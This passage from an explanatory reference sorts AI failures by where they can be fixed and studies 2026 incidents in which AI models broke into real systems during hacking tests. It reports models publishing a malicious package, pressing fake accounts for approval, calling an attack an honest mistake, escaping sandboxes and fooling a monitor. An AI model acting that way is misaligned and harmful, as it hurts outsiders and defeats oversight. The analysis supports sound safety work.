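| Verification-Induced Fabrication | Asked to check its work, the model confirms it without rechecking | Training artifact | Check against an outside source (scaffolding or institutions) |

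Beyer found these patterns while using Claude Opus 4.6 for legal research on several related lawsuits, over more than 660 hours and about 80 sessions. When a mistake recurred, he pointed it out and asked Claude what type of mistake it was, and together they named the common ones. Claude also helped write the post. Long use can reveal problems that a short test would miss, such as an instruction that gradually loses its effect, but one person's work with one model can't show how common the patterns are with other users, subjects or models.

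The method gives much weaker evidence about causes. A user sees only the conversation, not the training data or the network, and Beyer reports no test of the tags. He also warns that an AI asked what went wrong tends to invent a coherent justification. He calls this Retrospective Coherence Bias and counts it among his 22 patterns, though his table omits it. If he is right, Claude's opinions on its own mistakes are a poor basis for the taxonomy.

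Other evidence contradicts at least one of Beyer's tags. He calls Interpolation Error architectural, but Kalai and colleagues derive this kind of error without assuming any particular architecture. Llama and Gemma have the same general design but guess at very different rates. Beyer himself advises users to give the model more source material, which changes neither the architecture nor the training.

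The Confidence Calibration problem is probably not architectural either. Kalai and colleagues argue that models are usually well calibrated after pretraining, and they cite research showing that a model's internal activations carry information about whether its answer is right. The network can evidently represent uncertainty, so it's more likely that later training doesn't teach the model to express it.

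The four "training artifact" tags are more plausible, but they can send a report to the wrong team. The lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT assured him it was. Training might make that answer more reliable, but someone who wants to prevent the next false filing should first add a check that doesn't depend on the model.

Beyer argues that a single label hides differences that matter to users, and his descriptions help show those differences. A developer who learns that citations went wrong only near the end of a long memo could ask for the same memo at several lengths, count the errors, and test each possible fix. None of the six patterns covers the outdated regulation, where the model made no mistake. To trace that error, she would need to know which document the application retrieved and the date of its last update.

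## Break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026

In 2026, several AI models under test wrongly stated in their reasoning that the systems they faced were simulated, and then attacked real ones. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Companies and governments use these exercises to measure how well a model can hack, so they switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

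### What the models did

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 and a fourth on 9 September. The exercises came from an outside partner, which Anthropic identified as Irregular. Each prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

| Model | How the exercise went wrong | What the model did to outsiders | How it ended |
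|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model reached the real internet early on | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security vendor's database | PyPI removed the package within an hour |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag on its assigned target | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded user data and deleted records | The company's service stopped responding |
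| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring organisation's system | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |

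The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told them to avoid it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the permitted scope across 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

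In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means and guessed that its target used software from a GitHub project whose developer had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When a reviewer objected, it claimed to have made an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The developer never accepted the change, and AISI found no real harm.

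*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites similar incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability in a real outside service during an evaluation by another company, and Google said one of its models had entered three outside systems.

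### The case for blaming the test environment

Many security specialists put the fault outside the model. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, called OpenAI's case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's case. Gradient Flow's *The biggest AI risks sit outside the model* argues that calling OpenAI's models rogue "explains little", because people had decided to switch off the filters and had isolated the network less well than they assumed.

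In July, Anthropic made a similar diagnosis, describing its incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its reasoning. It withdrew that diagnosis in September after replaying the runs, and now says it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It also blames two faults in the models: *biased reasoning*, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and *recklessness* in pursuing a task.

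The bias was clearest in Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the tool results from the PyPI run one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly but mostly didn't while it had a task to finish.

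The researchers then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 chose its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the signs. A direct statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

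The other three incidents look less like problems with the weights alone. Opus 4.7's reasoning described the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model touched the company's site in 69% of replays without a notice forbidding access, 23% with the notice, and none with an operator's note. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. In every replay where researchers gave the internal research model a working command for ending the task, it used the command within four turns of losing its target. Stating the scope and providing a working way to end the task are changes to the scaffolding, and they might have been enough to prevent these three incidents.

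Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July statement that, in the most recent incident, the model stopped unprompted when it recognised a real target, which was the behaviour Anthropic most wanted. This good news has not held up well, because the same model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

### AISI's replay

AISI's replay of the GitHub attack is the best evidence on whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. During a long task, the scaffolding periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. It described real people as simulated "personas", so they first made that wording neutral. They then made up to 16 further edits suggesting or stating that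 the developer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.

The researchers let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the tool results so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked it direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to 16.

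After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, and any rate in that range is far too high a failure rate for a rule against attacking strangers.

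This tests a change to the scaffolding with the weights held fixed, and the change did not fix the problem for Mythos 5. The result also weakens the explanation that the model was simply mistaken about where it was, since the model answered correctly when asked and then acted against its answer. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but this is a hypothesis because they had no access to the training process.

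One weakness of the replay is that it starts in the middle of an attack. Anthropic found that an instruction to stay in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed it. This could explain why Anthropic's plain statement stopped the PyPI upload while AISI's edits failed. The statement came directly before the next action, whereas the edits were in a summary of earlier work that already contained the plan. A model given the same facts at the start of the task might never have begun the attack.

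### Whether newer models are safer

Both organisations also built simulated exercises that tempt a model to attack outsiders, and tested several models in them. AISI counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving someone.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
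|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |

Mythos 5 is the worst model in both columns, and the Claude models released after it do much better. OpenAI's newer models tend to do worse than its older ones, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. The two columns show different amounts of improvement in the newer Claude models. Anthropic's definition of harm is broader, and its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour.

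The simulations are much harsher than an ordinary exercise because they put the model in the situation that preceded the real attacks, with a task it can't complete by permitted means. Their percentages therefore don't show how often a model would attack in an ordinary exercise. When Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, it found break-ins in six, about one in 23,500.

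The improvement in the newer Claude models is hard to interpret because they mention much more often than Mythos 5 that they may be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in 2% of AISI's runs. A model that suspects such a test generally doesn't attack. Suppose a model attacks in 61% of the runs it takes for ordinary exercises and never in the others. If it recognises 2% of the runs as tests, it will attack in about 60% of all runs, like Mythos 5. If it recognises 98%, it will attack in about 1%, like Opus 5, even though it still attacks in 61% of the runs it doesn't recognise.

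Leaving out the runs with such remarks wouldn't solve the problem, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified it as a test of alignment in 45% of its answers.

Simulated tests can also overstate how often models attack, because a model that correctly concludes the outside world is fake may attack more freely than it would on the real internet. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be higher than it would be against a real developer. AISI still counts these attacks as misconduct because the instructions put the targets out of scope whether or not they were real. That is reasonable, given that models also called the real internet a simulation.

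The models' explanations for not completing attacks are some evidence of real improvement. When Mythos 5 failed to complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble opening an account. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. But a model might write the same thing if it detected that it was in an alignment test.

Anthropic has more direct evidence that training matters. It took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued training it with more tasks that teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks are impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting that. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this second version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. The comparison used simulations, so the extra training could also have made the model better at recognising an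 alignment test.

Anthropic had tried early versions of these tasks on Mythos 5 before its release. It left them out of the final model, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake and doubts that they caused much of the laziness. It traded safety for usefulness based on poor estimates of how the tasks affected each.

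### Stopping an incident and removing a disposition

Cutting the internet connection would have prevented the break-ins during both Anthropic's and AISI's tests. Anthropic says this about its own tests, and the models in AISI's test did not have to escape from anything to reach the internet. Anthropic's tests would have lost little usefulness, because they were supposed to be offline. AISI's would have lost more, because AISI used the open internet to see what the models could do at full strength, but it no longer connects models to the internet by default. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) holds that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves, and treats the model's alignment as a separate question.

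They are separate because a model's *disposition*, its tendency to act in a certain way when it gets the chance, remains even when it no longer has the chance. Isolating Mythos 5 stops it from attacking anyone but doesn't change its weights. Something in the model therefore still needs fixing, even though the fault in the incidents lay outside it.

Whether the disposition matters depends on where else the model will be used. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to hack anything and the usual filters are on. But in its simulations of ordinary software work, with tasks that could not be finished inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out of the sandbox in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Milder signs had appeared during Mythos 5's training. In about 0.025% of episodes, mostly computer tasks on mock websites,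 it did things like guessing large numbers of passwords or bypassing logins, and justified them by saying that the site was simulated. Isolation is not a practical fix for many agents, because they need internet access to be useful.

Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's models reportedly escaped their sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. As models get better at hacking, laboratories can rely less on isolation alone.

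Biased reasoning can also weaken a safeguard in another layer. Anthropic uses a second model to read the records of finished runs and flag dangerous conduct. When Anthropic tried this monitor on the PyPI run, it flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A fault in the weights had weakened a control in the deployment architecture, and hiding the reasoning from the monitor largely restored the control without retraining Mythos 5.

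### Where OWASP and ATLAS would file the break-ins

The closest entry on OWASP's LLM list is Excessive Agency, since the systems had more access than their exercises needed. This label fits Anthropic's cases well and points to the right remedy for them, which is closing the connection. It fits AISI's less well because AISI had chosen the access for a purpose. OWASP's separate list for agents has an entry called Rogue Agents, which emphasizes the model. The targets, such as PyPI and the GitHub developer, would probably call these supply-chain attacks, and it made little difference to them whether a person or a program was responsible.

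ATLAS could record most of the steps, such as creating accounts and publishing a poisoned package. But it assumes an adversary, and here the adversary was the system under test, working for people who intended no harm to outsiders. Most of the victims' systems were also ordinary software, which MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers better. A defender could use either catalogue to block the same steps next time. But to choose between rewriting a prompt and retraining a model, Anthropic needs to know that Opus 4.7 stops when told it lacks permission while Mythos 5 often carries on, and neither catalogue would record this difference.

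### What changed afterwards

| Layer | Changes reported | Part of the failure it could fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anthropic expanded its training on limits and repaired or removed training tasks that rewarded cheating | The disposition to attack outsiders when a task gets stuck | Some risk in every test, since no training has been shown to bring the rate to zero outside simulations |
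| Scaffolding | Anthropic tried scope notes and a working exit in replays, but its September assessment doesn't list either as a change it made | Probably the incidents with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and the internal research model | Mythos 5's attacks, which continued despite explicit warnings |
| Deployment architecture | AISI ended standard internet access; Anthropic built monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox, and in October suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations | Break-ins during tests | The disposition, and agents that need the internet for their work |
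| Institutions | Anthropic set security requirements for test partners, added impossible exercises to its pre-release tests, and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate | Careless test design, late detection and late disclosure | The model's behaviour, unless somebody also changes another layer |

AISI also planned real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

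On this evidence, changes to the deployment architecture can prevent break-ins during tests, but retraining alone can't yet, because even a low rate of attacks on strangers is unacceptable and nobody can measure the rate well. The remedy for Mythos 5's disposition must be in the weights, at least until somebody finds a prompt or summary that works better than AISI's. The incidents with the other three Claude models had several possible fixes, so classifying them under one layer would hide the easiest fix.

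The remedy for late detection lies mainly with institutions, though they depend on good logs. The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January, and Anthropic's first search missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice what their models had done, according to a Washington Post report collected by the AI Incident Database.

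Anthropic did not find the Opus 4.6 break-in until at least six months after it happened. Until then, it could not warn the affected party, who could not protect themselves from something they hadn't heard about. A closed connection would have prevented the break-in. Shortening the delay would have required someone assigned to check what the models had done to outsiders, and a deadline for telling those affected.

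## Misuse, and who is required to act

The people who ran those cybersecurity tests meant no harm to outsiders. In misuse, the user does mean harm, and the system does what the user asks. The remedy is harder to place because a model can write the same email, word for word, for a fraudster as for an honest shop.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Their case rests on the example of phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask her to click a link. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails, including those marketing departments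 need. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can protect against phishing regardless of who wrote the message.

They make a similar argument about disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false could summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading context. They cite social media research that found true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

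Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. They want models to refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then corrected themselves when a reader pointed out that a model can't verify consent. Many developers have their models refuse all nudes anyway, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff. The model lacks context here, as it does with the email, but a blanket refusal burdens honest users far less.

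The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied that safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that it is sometimes sensible to change the model. Other changes belong in the system or its deployment, and he thinks that choosing among them takes careful judgement in each case, not a blanket rule. Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is still useful, so the two sides differ mostly on how often the model is the right place to start.

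### Two requests

Suppose a user asks for a polite email telling a supplier's customers that its bank details have changed, and one such request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster. A model that refused them all would turn away 999 honest users to stop one fraudster. No provider would accept a model that much less useful, so by this reference's test a change to the weights can't fix the failure. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an email service is better placed to stop this fraud, because it can check the sender's real address, the link, and how many other people received the same message.

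A user might instead ask for step-by-step help in making a virus more contagious, and say he wants to release it in a crowded station. The request itself provides enough context to justify refusing, and refusing barely affects honest users. Downstream defences are also much weaker here than against phishing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that capable models may let people weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against one takes years even when all goes well, as with the US Covid vaccine programme. O'Keefe's position fits this request better.

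Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. That was a stronger reply in 2024, when models could give less practical help. Their other argument, which has held up better, is that a careful attacker won't reveal his purpose and will instead ask a series of ordinary questions about biology. A model could block all of those only by refusing to help with bioengineering in general. Refusal training can therefore stop requests that state a harmful purpose, but not those that hide it.

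For disguised requests, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who is asking. A service could verify a user's identity or employer, which is harder to fake than a cover story. A virologist at a known laboratory would get an answer that an anonymous account would not. This check is part of the deployment architecture. It would shut out some honest people, such as a student without a laboratory affiliation. The company hosting the model can also review an account's history. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an account may have made hundreds of requests and a later attack can reveal what they were for.

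### What open weights change

Identity checks, account histories and output filters all run on the hosting company's computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody with enough hardware can run the model without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such outside safeguards as trivial for users to disable. Users can also remove the model's own refusals with a little extra training, and people have already altered thousands of open text models for this purpose.

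A developer also cannot take back the release of an open model. When OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people download more than three million times a month.

Open weights make little difference for the email. A scanner works just as well on a message from a downloaded model, though no host can suspend the fraudster's account. Open weights matter a great deal for the virus, because the refusal, the filter and the identity check can all disappear. The developer's remaining remedies must come before release, when it chooses what the model learns and whether to publish it.

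Casper and colleagues review attempts to control what a model learns. Researchers have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by removing documents from the training data. One filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it removed many harmless documents too. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science and to fail for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Another team found a version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. It is unclear whether filtering can help with hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

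AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* describes a different approach, developed with Anthropic, that trains a model to keep dangerous knowledge in separate compartments, which the developer can remove before release. Both methods are remedies in the weights. Neither is a guarantee, since someone with enough data and computing power can teach the model the missing knowledge, so the realistic aim is to make that expensive.

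Few people in the industry want to stop open releases altogether. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged the US government not to restrict them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). They did so after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American ones. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not join them. But its CEO, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban too, partly because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

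Tests of this kind would help most if they measured what Narayanan and Kapoor call *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. In 2024 they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The estimate for software vulnerabilities should be redone, now that AI models have broken into real companies during tests. Most of those models were closed, but open ones trail them by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

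### The cheapest cost avoider

An engineer, a lawyer and an economist could all say that the remedy for phishing lies with the email service and still disagree about what to do. The engineer may mean that the service can stop the fraud, while the lawyer may mean that it should compensate the victims. The economist would want to know whether anyone else could stop the fraud for less.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should try to minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the cost of preventing them. One way to do this is to put liability on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, so that this party has a reason to act.

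In an invented example, phishing emails written with one hosted model cost the public $1 million a year, and four parties could each do something about it.

| Who acts | What they do | Yearly cost of acting | Losses that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Provider | Trains the model to refuse emails about payments | $5,000,000 in lost business | $100,000 | $5,100,000 |
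| Hosting company | Monitors accounts and suspends suspicious ones | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Email service | Scans links and senders | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Recipients | Telephone to confirm every request for payment | $2,000,000 in lost time | $50,000 | $2,050,000 |

Ignoring cost, three of the four could bring losses below $250,000. The email service does so at the lowest total cost, so it is the cheapest cost avoider. Adding the hosting company's monitoring wouldn't be worthwhile, because it would cost $300,000 and save only $100,000 if it stopped half of the remaining fraud.

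If a court makes the email service pay for all phishing losses, the service will buy the scanner, because it costs $300,000 and the losses are $1 million. If the court makes the model provider pay instead, the provider will compensate the victims and leave the model as it is, since refusing the emails would cost it five times as much. The fraud will then continue. Both companies would gain if the provider paid the email service to install a scanner, but such deals are hard to arrange when there are hundreds of models and thousands of email services.

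The ranking is different for the virus. Refusing an openly dangerous request takes the provider almost no effort, whereas everybody downstream would have to prepare for a pandemic. If the weights are going to be public, the developer may be the last party that can act easily, and only until release.

Who should pay depends on more than cost. The fraudster deserves to pay more than anyone, but victims can seldom find him. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from the good ones, but they see no legal way to enforce it. They also cite the least-cost-avoider principle to support a modest rule requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse to a set standard. The hosting company is not the cheapest avoider in the table, but it may be for crimes that scanners cannot detect.

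The real figures are mostly unknown. Developers disclose so little that in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could find no reliable evidence of how well monitoring works. Anticipating this kind of difficulty, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in 1972 putting liability on whichever party is best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. For AI, that could be the provider, who knows the model, or the deployer, who knows what it is for.

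### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties mainly by role, with more for providers than for deployers. It has applied in stages since 2025, and amendments in July 2026 moved several of the dates. The table is current as of December 2026 and is based on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and a summary by the law firm Cooley. The remedy layers are this reference's own classification.

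| Duty | Who has it | Start date | Remedy layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Weights, scaffolding, deployment architecture |
| Tell people they are talking to an AI; mark synthetic content | Providers | August 2026; for marking by older systems, 2 December 2026 | Scaffolding |
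| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | August 2026 | Institutions |
| Prevent sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Providers | 2 December 2026 | Any of the four |
| Not use AI to make such images | Deployers | 2 December 2026 | Institutions |
| Meet the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education | Providers and deployers | Not yet in force; December 2027 | Any of the four |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2028. A company that breaks the Act's transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Enforcement may be uneven at first, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that several countries had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for some systems.

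The new ban on sexual deepfakes followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025 Grok gained an image-editing feature, and within days people were using it to undress real women and girls. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, estimated that Grok produced at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

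This ban suits a failure with several possible remedies because it lets the provider choose any combination of safeguards that works. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not market a system that is intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble gives examples of safeguards from every layer: cleaning the training data, training refusals, designing safe prompts, filtering content, restricting use, detecting abuse, and having a procedure for acting on complaints.

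A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the images. A photographer who retouches landscapes with an unsafe system doesn't break it, but that lawful use doesn't excuse the provider for the missing safeguards.

This arrangement is harder to apply to models with open weights. A provider's duties after someone circumvents its safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, because nobody can patch a copy on a stranger's computer. The preamble also limits those duties to circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that someone who modifies a general-purpose model can legally become its provider, but only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Making duties follow the modification is sensible, since the person who made it now controls the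 modified weights, but it does little to stop someone who uploads them anonymously.

### Reports within 24 hours, and failures nobody has to report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with the security of connected hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

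- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report, due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident

Most of the Act's other obligations start in December 2027. Constantin points out that the Act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. If an attacker exploits a flaw in an agent's software to read customers' files, the manufacturer has to report it. But if the software has no flaw, and a customer gives the agent an administrator's password and it deletes the customer's records, there is no exploited vulnerability to report, and the manufacturer may not hear about the accident.

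The AI Act doesn't fill this gap. A coding or email agent used in an ordinary office will rarely count as high-risk, so even in December 2027 its deployer may have no duty under the Act to narrow its permissions. Neither law covers cases like that of PocketOS, the company whose agent deleted its production database.

The fraudster who sends the email commits a crime, but here too, neither law clearly requires anyone else to stop him. A false answer from a shop's chatbot is a similar case, because the transparency rules require that customers know they are talking to a machine but don't require its answers to be correct.

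Other laws partly cover these cases. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that many manufacturers also fall under NIS2, an EU law that sets its own reporting duties for organisations in important sectors. Data protection law can apply when an agent leaks personal information, and the Air Canada ruling shows that a company may owe compensation for what its chatbot tells a customer. But victims get compensation only after the harm, and only if they know about the harm and think a claim is worth the trouble.

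### Passing the problem on

These gaps strengthen the objection that sorting failures by remedy encourages each party to assign the remedy to someone else. A provider can say that the customer should have limited the agent's permissions, and quote Steve Wilson's view that the hardest problems lie outside the model. The customer can reply that a better model would not have misused those permissions.

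Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applications, made this kind of argument in response to a lawsuit Derek Mobley filed in 2023. Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and claimed that Workday had discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the employer and that its customers controlled the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims go ahead, on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of the decision to its software. She did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

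If it did, either side could probably have reduced the harm. Workday could have changed the model, and an employer could have compared rejection rates and had people review some of the rejected applicants. Workday's argument was about who makes the decision. That is a fair question about liability, but Workday could still have had something to repair. If a court had accepted the argument in full, applicants would have had to sue the employers one by one, though few of those employers could see how the software worked.

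This can happen even when a company acts in good faith. Anthropic first concluded that most of the remedy for its models' break-ins belonged in the test environment, then withdrew that diagnosis and made a new one after replaying the runs. Both diagnoses classified the failure by remedy, but only the second was based on an experiment.

The objection is therefore strongest against labels that a party assigns to its own failures without a test. It is also stronger against "must fix" labels than "can fix" labels, because each side gains by claiming that only the other can fix a failure. That claim is much harder to prove than the claim that the other side *can* fix it, which excuses nobody, since both may be able to.

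Sorting failures by symptom avoids arguments over blame, but mainly because it makes nobody responsible for fixing them. If a database records the PocketOS accident as "data loss", no particular team has to act. Recording the possible remedies would give the customer, the hosting company and the model's provider each something to do. They could still disagree about who should pay for the lost data, but each would know what it could change before another agent finds a token.
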